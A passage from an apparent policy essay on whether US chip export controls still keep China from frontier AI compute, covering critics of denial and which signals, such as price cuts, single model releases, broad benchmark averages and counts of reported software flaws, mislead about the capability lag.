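As of 2026, denial is far from losing this purpose. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has at least seven times as much AI compute as China, and that its lead was still growing in the first half of the year. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips made up more than a third of China's compute. Washington restricted these rentals in November, so China's share of AI compute may fall further if the rule works.

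Denial loses its purpose gradually. If China's compute grew from a seventh of America's to half, the controls would have lost much of their effect but not all of it. For that to happen within two years, China's compute would have to grow each year by a multiple almost twice that of America's. The controls could also lose their purpose even if the number of chips stayed the same, if extra compute stopped producing better research or more useful military work. Nobody has measured how soon that happens. It has already happened for some tasks, since an army that needs a few thousand agents to read satellite images can run them on the chips it has.

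Several critics of denial accept this distinction. Toner's argument against nonproliferation explicitly excludes policies aimed at the frontier. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, but consider them far less effective at keeping dangerous abilities from spreading. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

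*You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from the American law and economics think tank ICLE, is more sceptical. It argues that chips matter less in the long run than the cloud services, identity checks and monitoring systems through which people use AI. That is sound advice for stopping the misuse of hosted models, but it offers little against a state that runs downloaded weights on its own machines, because a shortage of chips is one of the few remaining limits on such a state.

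### Signals that mislead

A price cut may reflect a subsidy, a price war or a company's plans to go public. The cut is better evidence of lasting change if independent hosts in other countries charge about the same for the same weights and stay in business. A price rise can also be misleading, because a temporary chip shortage can raise prices without making the model less efficient.

One strong release is enough to defeat a government's aim of denying the ability permanently, but it is much weaker evidence of how long the next delay will be. Kimi K3 did well on general tests in July 2026 but poorly at hacking, and its successor caught up within months. A government should check whether a second developer can match the result before shortening its estimate of the lag.

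A general average can be badly wrong for a particular danger. Raschka's lag on a broad index is only about half the lag Barry found in hacking, so officials who planned cyber defences around the broad figure would probably underestimate the time they had. For biology, officials can't tell whether the broad figure is too short or too long.

The number of software flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer people are. By November, VulnCheck had found 1,654 duplicates among Anthropic's findings, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The number of systems that have installed a fix would be a much better measure of how well defenders have used the buffer, but nobody publishes that number.
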